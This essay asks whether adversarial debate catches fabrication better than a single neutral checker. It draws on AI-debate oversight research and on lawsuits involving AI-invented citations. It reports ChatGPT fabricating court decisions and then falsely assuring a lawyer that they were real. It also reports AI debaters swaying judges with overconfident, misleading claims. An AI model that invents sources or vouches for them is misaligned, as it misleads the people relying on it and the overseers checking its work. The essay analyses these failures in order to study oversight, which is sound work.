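# Does adversarial debate catch fabrication better than a single diligent checker?

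## The question, the terms and a simple model of detection

In adversarial debate, two parties argue opposite sides of a question and a third party decides between them. Common-law courts settle disputes this way. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a version in which both parties are AI models. They hope it will help with scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable AI system. Supporters expect debate to expose falsehoods because each side gains by pointing out the other's. The obvious alternative is a single careful checker who takes no side, looks up the source and reports what is there. Both courts and AI laboratories have produced evidence on which of the two catches more fabrications.

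One invented court decision shows who might catch a fabrication. On March 1, 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, a passenger suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief in a federal court in New York. It relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, which the chatbot ChatGPT had made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the trial judge, Castel, described what each party did. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, looked for the full decision at some stage, could not find it and kept silent. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the brief for style and signed it without opening any of the cited cases. Avianca's lawyers searched for the decision and told the court that they could not find it. The court also searched, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

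A fabrication is a claim that rests on a source, quotation or fact that does not exist, whether somebody invented it on purpose or an AI model produced it in error. In court, a fabricated citation is a reference to a decision that does not exist, or to words that a real decision does not contain. *Varghese* is a nonexistent decision, and its text repeatedly attributes invented language to real decisions, which it names correctly.

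Fabrication is related to, but distinct from, honest disagreement and misleading selection. In an honest disagreement, two lawyers read the same real ruling differently, and looking it up won't settle the matter. In a misleading selection, every stated fact is true, but the omissions mislead. An opponent who knows the subject has a clear advantage in catching a misleading selection, because only someone who knows the omitted facts can supply them. A stranger with a legal database may be just as good as that opponent at catching a fabrication such as an invented court decision.

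### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game that most AI work on debate builds on. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance the model that made the most useful true statement. The reward is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. In later experiments, the judge is often a weaker model instead of a human.

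Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer and would win if the debate stopped there. The first model then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two sides chose to contest, not everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

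The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test by experiment in each setting, though they also offered an analogy from complexity theory in which ideal debaters lead a limited judge to answers far beyond what the judge could work out alone. They named two conditions that matter a great deal for fabrication. The debaters must be roughly equal in strength, or the stronger one can tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. The disputed fact must also be open to inspection, because debate cannot settle how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

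"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. Two players took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. The dishonest player could mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to reveal, so the experiment tested debate against misleading selection but not against fabrication.

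A second game, which they played only informally, comes closer. Two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. They may say anything about it, and each may reveal one pixel. A player who invents the colour of a pixel loses as soon as the other reveals it, so an opponent who leaves it covered effectively concedes the point. One search can likewise expose an invented citation, but the opponent's silence counts as a concession only if the opponent has looked. Both players in the game see the whole photograph, whereas the opponent in a lawsuit may be silent because nobody searched the database.

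Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy, because experts in court explain their subject to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. Courts are also useful here because the opponents have real money at stake and there is a definite answer to whether a cited decision exists. But the analogy is loose. A model in the 2018 game may choose its answer, even the same answer as its rival, whereas a lawyer must argue for the client. A lawyer can also win on other grounds, which weakens the incentive to check the other side's citations.

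### Four arrangements for checking a claim

Writers on oversight compare debate with several other procedures, and the conclusions depend heavily on which one they choose.

In consultancy, one model argues unopposed for one answer before a judge, who may ask questions. A court hearing at which only one side appears has the same form. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is also in the judge's position.

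A neutral checker tests the claim against the record and gains nothing from either result. Examples include a law clerk who looks up citations and a program that searches a database for each one.

A critic is a model that reviews another model's answer and states either that it is right or why it is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes such a critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate, and separates the effect of its first statement from the effect of any exchange that follows.

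Full debate adds that exchange, usually with an opponent whose reward depends on winning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which two models defend opposite answers for three rounds, each reading the other's earlier arguments before making its next one.

Experiments most often compare debate with consultancy, and debate often wins, but the usual design makes this a weak test. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so the consultant argued for a falsehood half the time. A judge who always trusts such a consultant will be right half the time, however capable the model is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that the design has a sound statistical purpose, since it yields as many cases of a wrong model as of a right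 one. But it does not resemble the situation of a supervisor whose system is usually correct. They instead used open consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it will defend, and reported that even this modest procedure is hard to beat reliably.

Another variant gives the judge a separate case for each answer, without replies from either side. Recchia and colleagues trace this "double consultancy" to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where it was the strongest of the comparison procedures. If debate beats double consultancy, the replies themselves help the judge. But none of these comparisons includes a neutral checker. A win over consultancy shows that a judge does better with two advocates than with one, but not how either setup would compare with someone who checks the evidence directly. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight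 Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the related complaint that experiments on debate do not carry over to other methods of oversight.

Debate did worse than a lone checker in one direct comparison. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tests models on finding errors in other models' output, such as deciding whether a generated mathematics problem meets all its requirements. It scores them with F2, which combines recall (the share of real errors flagged) with precision (the share of flags that are right) and gives recall more weight. On four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Debaters swayed the judge with overconfident phrases, calling sound work "fundamentally flawed". The tasks involve reasoning errors rather than invented sources, but the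 results show that an opponent can mislead a judge as well as inform it.

### How a fabrication survives

In a simple model of detection, a party catches a fabrication only if it checks the claim and the check succeeds. Its chance of detection is the probability that it checks the claim times the probability that the check succeeds. If two parties have detection chances *a* and *b*, and their misses are independent, the fabrication gets past both with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

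Suppose a brief cites 30 decisions, one of them invented, and each takes ten minutes to look up. The opponent spends three hours checking 18 of them, chosen at random, so the chance of checking the invented one is 0.6. Checking the invented decision exposes it nine times in ten. The check can fail because a searcher who finds nothing may assume the decision exists anyway, as Schwartz did when he supposed that *Varghese* might be unpublished. The opponent therefore detects the invention with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The court's staff spend two hours checking 12 decisions and succeed at the same rate, so their probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the two checks are independent, both miss the invention with probability 0.46 × 0.64, or about 29%.

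Assuming that the two parties' misses are independent is optimistic, because a court may take an opponent's silence as a sign that the citations are in order and so check less when the opponent has missed something. Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants use a formula for this kind of dependence. If *k* is the second party's ordinary chance of a miss and *d* is the degree of dependence, the second party's chance of a miss after the first has missed is *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*. The standard handbook sets *d* at 5%, 14.3% or 50% for low, moderate or high dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook's compilers assumed those values without evidence. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students running a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100%, though each rests on only one or two joint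 failures.

At high dependence, the court's chance of missing a fabrication that the opponent missed rises from 64% to 82%, and the fabrication survives 38% of the time. At complete dependence, the court catches nothing that the opponent missed.

| Who checks the 30 citations | Chance that the fabrication survives |
|---|---|
| Opponent alone, 3 hours | 46% |
| Court alone, 2 hours | 64% |
| Both, independent misses | 29% |
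| Both, moderate dependence | 32% |
| Both, high dependence | 38% |
| Both, complete dependence | 46% |
| One neutral checker, 5 hours | 10% |

In the last row, one checker has the same five hours that the opponent and the court spend in total. That is enough time to look up all 30 citations, so the one-in-ten failure rate is the only remaining source of error. The pair does worse because its members duplicate each other's work. On average, they check about seven citations twice and leave another seven unchecked.

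A small change to the model reverses the result. An opponent doesn't choose citations at random, and will probably start with the decisions most important to the other side's argument. If the invented decision is among them, the opponent is sure to check it within the same three hours and catches it nine times in ten. With the court's independent help, the fabrication then survives only about 6% of the time, less often than with the neutral checker. Checking the important decisions first doesn't help the opponent catch a fabrication in a minor supporting citation.

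In another case, everyone has time to check everything but the error is hard to see, such as a false quotation in a long, genuine ruling. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard calculation that if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two independent inspectors find 91%. A single checker who reads everything twice spends the same total time but tends to repeat the same oversights. If the two readings are highly dependent, the formula above gives about 80%. A second person helps here to the extent that they miss different errors from the first.

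Two readers can miss the same fabrications even if they never confer. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that models with one fixed detection rate can mislead badly when some misprints are harder to spot than others. If half of all fabrications are easy and each reader finds 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader finds 45%, each reader still finds 70% on average. But about 15% of fabrications now survive both readers, nearly all of them hard ones, instead of the 9% that would survive if every fabrication had the same 70% chance of being found.

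The usual way of estimating how many errors remain goes wrong in the same circumstances. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) recounts a method the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975, which estimates the total number of errors by multiplying the two readers' counts and dividing by the number of errors they both found. For 100 fabrications of this mixed kind, each reader would find 70, with about 55 in common, which gives an estimate of 89. Together the readers would have found 85, so they would conclude that four remain, when the actual number is 15.

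AI models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On the same items, models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap within a developer's own models, so it is unclear how much using models from different companies helps. Mixing strong models with weaker ones did add independent evidence in the 2026 study. That study tested preferences between responses, not detection of fabricated sources, and the overlap may be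 smaller where a model can look the source up. The overlap matters for debate because the easiest way to get debaters of equal strength, as the 2018 proposal recommends, is to use two copies of one model, and two copies are the most likely to overlook the same thing.

### Equal effort

The worked example gives each procedure the same total number of hours, and any fair comparison needs a similar control. Two people usually spend more time than one, so a pair may do better merely because it worked longer. In Cymek's experiments, volunteers searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets. Pairs found more targets than people working alone, but they also spent more time in total. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks searched for less time than first inspectors, which is an example of the dependence described in the previous section.

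In AI experiments, computation takes the place of hours, and an apparent gain can disappear when both methods use the same amount. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares one model answering alone with three models that discuss a question for three rounds. Discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four sets of questions. It had no advantage over a majority vote among nine separate answers, which used the same amount of computation, and on one set the vote was 2.3 points more accurate. *PACE* (2026) cites several other studies from the same year with similar results. The models in these discussions cooperated, without assigned sides or a judge, so the results do not settle whether debate with a true opponent has an advantage.

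To control for length in experiments with a judge, Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, so that judges read no more in a debate than in a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant to consultancy on their programming tasks, but this did not close the gap with debate because the second consultant supplied more advocacy and no independent check.

Comparing the two at equal hours leaves out one of the main arguments for an opponent, that an opponent may be willing to work longer. A defendant facing a large judgment may pay for days of searching, while a salaried checker has an hour. This is a real advantage, and in the model it raises the chance of checking. It needs a separate comparison that counts the cost of the extra days, because paying the neutral checker for the same days might work as well.

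## Mata v. Avianca and Flycatcher: the opponent finds the fake cases

Avianca had a strong reason to look up *Varghese*. In January 2023 the airline had asked the court to dismiss Mata's suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, an international air travel treaty that sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyers answered that a bankruptcy had paused this limit, and *Varghese* was one of several decisions they cited in support. If those decisions were sound, Avianca might lose its motion.

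### Mata v. Avianca

The airline's lawyers replied on March 15, two weeks after the brief. In five pages, they told the court that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They listed seven missing decisions by name and citation, putting each in quotation marks to distinguish it from real cases. They did not openly accuse anyone of inventing the decisions, but Castel read the accusation as implied.

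Both complaints held up. Mata's lawyers eventually admitted that ChatGPT had invented six decisions. Another, *Zicherman*, did not exist as cited, although the Supreme Court had decided a different case of that name. Among the real decisions in the brief, Castel found one that supported the point it was cited for and a second that partly did.

For almost a month after the reply, Mata's lawyers neither withdrew their brief nor explained it. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and assumed ChatGPT must have found the cases somewhere.

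After its own search also failed, the court used a power that Avianca lacked. On April 11 Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions and warned that the suit would be dismissed if he didn't. Castel added *Zicherman* the next day. LoDuca got an extra week by claiming to be on vacation, though Schwartz was the one who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of every decision except *Zicherman*.

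Anyone who read the invented opinions could see that something was wrong. *Varghese* begins as a widow's claim over a death and turns into a complaint by a different Varghese about an overbooked flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as a precedent. On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be punished, and on May 25 Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. After a hearing on June 8, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, payable to the court. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) reported that the court also dismissed Mata's suit, as Avianca had sought since January.

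Avianca gave the court an early and specific warning. We can't know whether the court would have searched for the cases without it. The simple model of detection allowed for a court that checks less carefully when the opponent stays silent. Here the effect may have worked the other way, with Avianca's discovery prompting the court to check.

But Avianca's lawyers could report only that they had found nothing, and a search can fail for innocent reasons, such as an unpublished ruling or a mistyped number. The order to produce copies made the people who had cited the cases responsible for resolving that doubt. The court could have shown that *Varghese* was fake without their help, because a different case appears at that citation in the printed reports, but it could not discover alone who had known. Under oath, Schwartz admitted that he had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, and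 LoDuca admitted that he was not the one on vacation.

Those admissions mattered because a federal court in New York must find bad faith, a harder test than carelessness, before it punishes a lawyer on its own initiative. The airline's reply also mattered, because Mata's lawyers had kept relying on the cases after the airline told them the cases could not be found. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had confessed soon after the reply or the April orders.

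Schwartz's own check was useless because he asked ChatGPT, which had fabricated *Varghese*, whether the case was real. ChatGPT answered that it was and that the two main legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, both had it. Searching either database would have been an independent check, but his firm subscribed to neither.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In Flycatcher, a co-defendant's lawyer, who was not strictly an opponent, found the fake cases. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued 19 named defendants for trademark infringement and related wrongs. On June 20, 2025, two of them, Affable Avenue and Top Experience, filed separate motions to dismiss the complaint. Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, read Affable's brief and found the errors. He and Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, were asking the court for the same result, and the plaintiffs had not yet responded.

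According to Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the false citations on June 22. He gave Feldman until five o'clock the next day to withdraw the brief and warned that Top's lawyers would otherwise have a professional duty to tell the court. Feldman blamed the loss of a database subscription and asked MacMull to check a new draft, but MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already notified the court. On June 26, MacMull wrote to the court, reporting at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

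Feldman's errors continued after they were exposed. Failla ordered him to explain himself, and his July 11 response contained a quotation from *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that decision. The court found this error after noticing a contrast in style between the response, which was full of ornate prose about the scribes of Ashurbanipal, and Feldman's next letter, which opened with a nine-line run-on sentence. The contrast made the court suspicious, so it examined both documents more closely and used a Google search to trace the quotation to an article on the website of a law firm, Goldberg Segalla.

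On July 18 Failla warned Feldman that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, which does not exist. MacMull reported that too. Several lawyers in the suit, including Feldman, had earlier cited the real *Himmelstein* decision correctly.

The same thing happened in LeTennier, a New York appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The plaintiff's lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the opposing side's opening brief. That side kept citing fake cases in later filings, until its appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. In both cases, somebody had to check each new document because the lawyer who had not verified the first brief did not verify the later ones either.

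At the hearing in August, again under oath, Feldman said that 14 of the 60 cases in his first brief did not exist. He said AI programs had reviewed the brief in three rounds and that he had never fully checked the citations himself. Failla disbelieved much of his account, including his suggestion that the reviewing programs had introduced the errors, so his testimony is weak evidence about how well those programs work. If the three rounds did take place, the brief still had nonexistent cases in it afterward.

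On February 5, 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost the suit without a ruling on the merits of its defence. She acknowledged that this was an extraordinary sanction and imposed it because Feldman had persisted after repeated warnings. She left the amount of damages for later and allowed MacMull to claim his fees from Feldman.

In October, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The order is almost certainly from Flycatcher, because the judge had already ended a case over the lawyer's AI-generated citations and the money went to the lawyers who found them, as Failla had provided for.

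MacMull could list the errors and set a deadline, but only the court could make Feldman answer truthfully or withdraw anything. It is awkward, though, for the court to have to find the fabrications as well. Castel and Failla both quote an appellate warning that a judge who imposes sanctions unprompted may be acting as "accuser, fact finder and sentencing judge". When someone outside the court finds the fabrications, that person takes over part of the accuser's role.

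### Sullivan & Cromwell's motion

Feldman and Schwartz lacked easy access to the main legal databases. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known law firms in New York, had written rules and mandatory training on AI, but an opponent still caught its errors first. On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed false citations and told Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible, learned of the problem a week after the filing and reported it to the court two days later.

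Sullivan & Cromwell's letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) describes two safeguards that failed. The first was the firm's AI policy, which required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", but the people who prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The second was a general citation review, which applied whether or not anyone had used AI. It missed the AI errors and others that Dietderich attributed at least partly to human mistakes.

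Dietderich did not explain why the second review failed, but the attached corrections suggest a possible reason. They cover 21 paragraphs of the motion, and many fix a wrong page, volume or year, or the wording of a quotation from a real decision. A reviewer who checks only that a citation has the proper form, or that a case of that name exists, will miss these errors, because catching them requires opening the decision at the cited page.

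The firm's rules were stricter than anything in Mata, so the case shows that a written duty to check does not guarantee that the check happens. It is weaker evidence that opponents catch fabrication better than diligent neutral checkers, because the firm did not carry out at least one of its internal safeguards and the reviewers worked for the firm, which wanted the motion to succeed.

The motion also asked for part of its relief without advance notice to the other side. If the court had ruled on that part before Boies Schiller read the papers, the judge would have heard from only one side, as in consultancy, and the court's staff would have been the only outside check.

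### When looking pays

An opponent who thinks only of cost and benefit will check a filing when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that a search turns up a fabrication, *G* is the gain from exposing one, and *C* is the cost of looking. The chance *p* combines two things, the likelihood that the filing contains a fabrication and the likelihood that the search catches it.

In Mata, Avianca's main defence was at stake, so the search was worthwhile even without a fee award. The airline never asked for one, and Castel decided that ordering one was not warranted.

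Other opponents have asked to be paid for dealing with invented citations, and courts have often agreed. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) collects several examples. In Williams v. Honl, an Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 for responding to a brief with invented citations and to the court's order about it. In Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners, a federal court in Arizona ordered payment both for identifying the fabrications and for the sanctions motion that followed. In Support Community v. MPH International, a California federal court awarded fees and let the defendant refile its motion only if it removed the invented cases without replacing them, a condition that may have helped the plaintiff more than the money did.

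Fee awards change the inequality less than one might expect from their size. Suppose a search costs $1,500, and proving the fabrication and pursuing it in court costs another $10,000. The gain *G* is then the value of the exposure in the lawsuit minus the $10,000. If the court later repays both sums, the finder keeps the whole benefit, but it still pays the $1,500 whenever a search finds nothing.

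| Chance that the search finds a fabrication | Benefit in the lawsuit needed without a fee award | Benefit needed if the court repays all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $85,000 | $73,500 |
| 10% | $25,000 | $13,500 |
| 50% | $13,000 | $1,500 |

The award lowers the required benefit by $11,500 in every row. That reduction is less than a seventh of the required benefit when the chance is 2%, and almost nine tenths when it is 50%. Fee awards therefore help most when an opponent already suspects something, and help little when the opponent is deciding whether to check an ordinary filing from a lawyer with a good reputation.

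The Illinois case of Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority shows how finding one fake citation can make it more worthwhile to look for others. A jury had awarded $24.1 million over the lead poisoning of two children. Goldberg Segalla, the firm whose website supplied Feldman's false quotation, represented the housing authority and cited a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*. According to Above the Law (2025), the plaintiffs then checked the firm's other filings and found more problems. The first fake had raised *p* for everything else the firm had filed, and a second search cost little compared with the verdict the plaintiffs had to protect.

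In December 2025 the trial judge ordered Goldberg Segalla to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers, Larry Mason, to pay $10,000. The radio station Cities 92.9 reported that the full $59,500 went to the plaintiffs' law firm. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that Mason had signed off on the motion, while the colleague who reportedly used ChatGPT and did not check the result was not sanctioned. Such an order also gives the last person to approve a filing a reason to check it.

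Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) attributes the largest awards to opponents who have learned to ask to be paid for their time. If the $59,500 had all been profit, a $1,500 search would have been worth making whenever its chance of success exceeded about 2.5%. But the profit is much smaller to the extent that such an award repays hours already worked.

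Payments in other cases vary widely. In a bankruptcy case, the law firm Gordon Rees reimbursed more than $55,000 to the firms representing a hospital and its lender before the sanctions hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. A Massachusetts federal judge capped the payment at $10,000 in a dispute covered by Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

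Payment is also uncertain. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, two defendants pointed out the nonexistent cases. A third asked for fees only after the court had taken up the matter. The judge refused because that defendant's reply had not mentioned the fake cases and nothing showed that its lawyer had spent time on them. Barago notes that a California appeals court also refused payment in Noland, where the opponents had not alerted it to the fabrications. These refusals strengthen the incentive to check, since a party that waits for somebody else to do it may get nothing.

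Under Rule 11, the federal rule on improper filings, a court can order payment of the opponent's fees only if the opponent has formally moved for sanctions. The rule first gives the other lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and if the lawyer promptly does so, the side that found the fake cases may recover nothing under the rule. When the court acts on its own, as in Mata, a penalty under the rule goes to the court. Failla avoided the restriction on fees in Flycatcher by relying on the court's inherent powers and on a separate statute about lawyers who needlessly multiply proceedings.

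Even in Flycatcher, the side that found the errors did not get the main benefit. Top's lawyers were awarded fees, but the default judgment went to the plaintiffs, who had not reported the original errors. When several parties could check a brief and all would benefit, each has some reason to leave the work to the others. MacMull checked anyway. He cited his professional duty as the reason for telling the court, though he had that duty only because he had already checked.

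## Noland, Torres Campos and Withers: the opponent misses the fake cases

In Mata and Flycatcher, another party's lawyers reported that they could not find the cited cases. In three more recent lawsuits, opposing lawyers did not object to fabricated citations. An appeals court caught the problem in Noland. In Torres Campos, the trial court also missed it and included two nonexistent cases in its own order. In Withers, lawyers on both sides cited nonexistent cases.

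### Noland v. Land of the Free

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions. The trial court ruled against her without a trial, and she appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from court decisions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of them were fabricated and that the reply brief contained many more.

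Most of the misquoted decisions were real. The brief attributed a passage about repeated motions for summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real case that never mentions summary judgment. It also attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert v. MacDonald*, another real case, which contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics". A word search of either decision would have shown that the quotation wasn't in it.

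The owners' lawyer, Michael Yadegari, answered Noland's arguments on their merits and did not mention the quotations. The court concluded that the owners' side had apparently learned of the problem only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself.

Yadegari, the opposing lawyer, had a personal reason to check Noland's citations. He had asked to postpone the trial because an SUV had run him over while he was riding a scooter, and Noland accused him of making this up to gain time. To support the accusation, her brief cited *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, in which a court had supposedly punished "similar baseless claims of personal hardship". The case appears to be invented, but Yadegari apparently did not look it up.

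The court found the fabrications by trying to read the cases, and it concluded that Mostafavi had not read them. It had to rule on each of Noland's arguments, so it had a reason to look up the cases even though the appeal was weak. It complained of the "excessive time" this took and ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000.

The court refused to make him pay the owners' legal fees as well, because they had not alerted it to the fabrications and had not filed a statement of their fees. Commentators have concentrated on the first reason. The legal technology site LawNext reported that the court denied both fees and costs because the owners' lawyer had failed to report or even detect the fake citations. But the owners did recover their ordinary appeal costs, and the missing statement alone might have been enough to defeat the fee request. The ruling therefore supports a duty to check less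 strongly than its reputation suggests.

### Torres Campos v. Munoz

Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, two years after his domestic partnership with Leslie Munoz ended. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free and refused the request in a letter to Torres Campos's lawyer. The letter relied on two California decisions, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, which supposedly required courts to consider the emotional stability of the people involved.

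Neither case exists as Bonar cited it, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026). The page she gave for *Twigg* belongs to a criminal case. A real *Teegarden* exists, but it has a different citation and year and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. The fake cases then appeared in three more documents before anyone objected.

| Document | Fake cases in it | Who could have looked them up |
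|---|---|---|
| Bonar's letter | *Twigg* and *Teegarden* | Torres's lawyer |
| Munoz's statement to the trial court | *Twigg* | Torres's lawyer and the trial court |
| The formal order that Torres's lawyer drafted | *Twigg* and *Teegarden* | Torres's lawyer and the trial court |
| Bonar's first filing in the appeals court | *Twigg* and *Teegarden* | Torres's side and the appeals court |

Torres disputed the facts in Munoz's statement but did not question *Twigg*. In September 2024 a court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, held a hearing, made no visitation orders and told Torres's lawyer to write up the formal order, as trial courts often do. The draft cited both fake cases as grounds for denying Torres custody, and the commissioner signed it.

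It is unclear how the cases got into the draft. The order presents them as cases that "the Court notes", and the commissioner approved the text as matching the oral ruling, so Torres's lawyer may have been recording the commissioner's own words rather than copying from Bonar. Nobody made a transcript, and Bonar said she couldn't recall whether anyone had argued the cases at the hearing. Either way, Torres's lawyer put two cases that weighed against her own client into a court order without looking them up.

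The error came to light almost by accident. In August 2025 the appeals court dismissed Torres's appeal because he had not filed an opening brief. He asked the court to reinstate it, Bonar cited both fake cases in reply, and the court refused. Nothing in its later opinion suggests the court had looked up the cases by then. Torres's side first called them "invented case law" in a second request. The opinion lists David Beavans as Torres's lawyer on appeal and refers to the lawyer who drafted the order as "her", so Torres's side may have caught the fake cases because a new lawyer read them.

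Bonar insisted to the court that *Twigg* was a legitimate decision, gave two more citations and an exact date for it, and blamed the other side's failure to find it on "inadequate database searches". The new details were false too. The court reinstated the appeal and ordered her to produce a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter. As in Mata, the demand for a copy ended the argument, and Bonar admitted the case did not exist.

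*Twigg* came from a Reddit article about pet custody that a friend had sent Munoz. Bonar, the lawyer who introduced the case, was also the first person misled by its presence in the trial court's official record. She said she had assumed that somebody had already vetted the citations because they were in that record. In *Citation Laundering* (2026), James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, describes this process, in which fake cases gain legitimacy "by passing through real legal documents".

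Torres argued that an order resting on fictional law could not stand. The appeals court agreed that the commissioner had erred, since a court abuses its discretion when it relies in material part on cases that don't exist. But Torres had forfeited the complaint, because a party generally cannot challenge a ruling on appeal over an error it could have raised in the trial court but didn't. This rule encourages parties to object while the trial court can still correct the mistake and discourages them from saving an objection in case they lose.

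Torres had forfeited his objection by not speaking up, and his own lawyer had written the order he was attacking. The court could have excused the forfeiture but declined, because doing so would have excused his lawyer's breach of her duty to verify what she submitted. It upheld the order, and Bonar's client kept the dog. Bonar had to pay $5,000 for citing the fake cases in the appeals court.

The forfeiture rule gives lawyers a strong reason to check, because a client can lose the appeal over a missed fabrication. It's an odd way to distribute the loss, though, because the side that introduced the fake cases kept its victory, while a client who could hardly have been expected to look up *Twigg* himself lost his complaint. A Georgia appeals court had gone the other way in *Shahid v. Esaam* in 2025, which the California court cited, reversing an order that contained fake cases because they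 made meaningful review impossible.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. In briefs filed in the autumn of 2025, the City asked for judgment without a trial, Withers opposed this, and the City separately challenged the amount of an earlier fee award that its lawyers had to pay personally.

The trial judge, Sharion Aycock, could not find some of the cases. On December 10, *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) named six of them, four from the City's briefs and two from Withers's. Aycock acted on her own initiative and told the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing. They could not, and both sides admitted that the citations came from AI output that nobody had verified.

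Three of the City's fake cases were supposed to be recent decisions of the same federal court. One had a docket number with the initials SA, which also appear in the Withers docket number, so the City seems to have cited an invented ruling by Aycock to Aycock herself. She did not say whether this had made her suspicious. In her orders, she wrote only that the court was unable to locate the authorities.

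All four lawyers learned of the fake cases from that order, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026. The clearest failure by an opponent is that Withers's lawyers wrote a full response to the City's request for judgment without noticing that one of the cases it cited, *Miller v. City of Greenville*, did not exist. The other five citations are weaker evidence because Aycock stepped in about five weeks after the City's first motion, and the opposing lawyers may not yet have prepared an answer to them.

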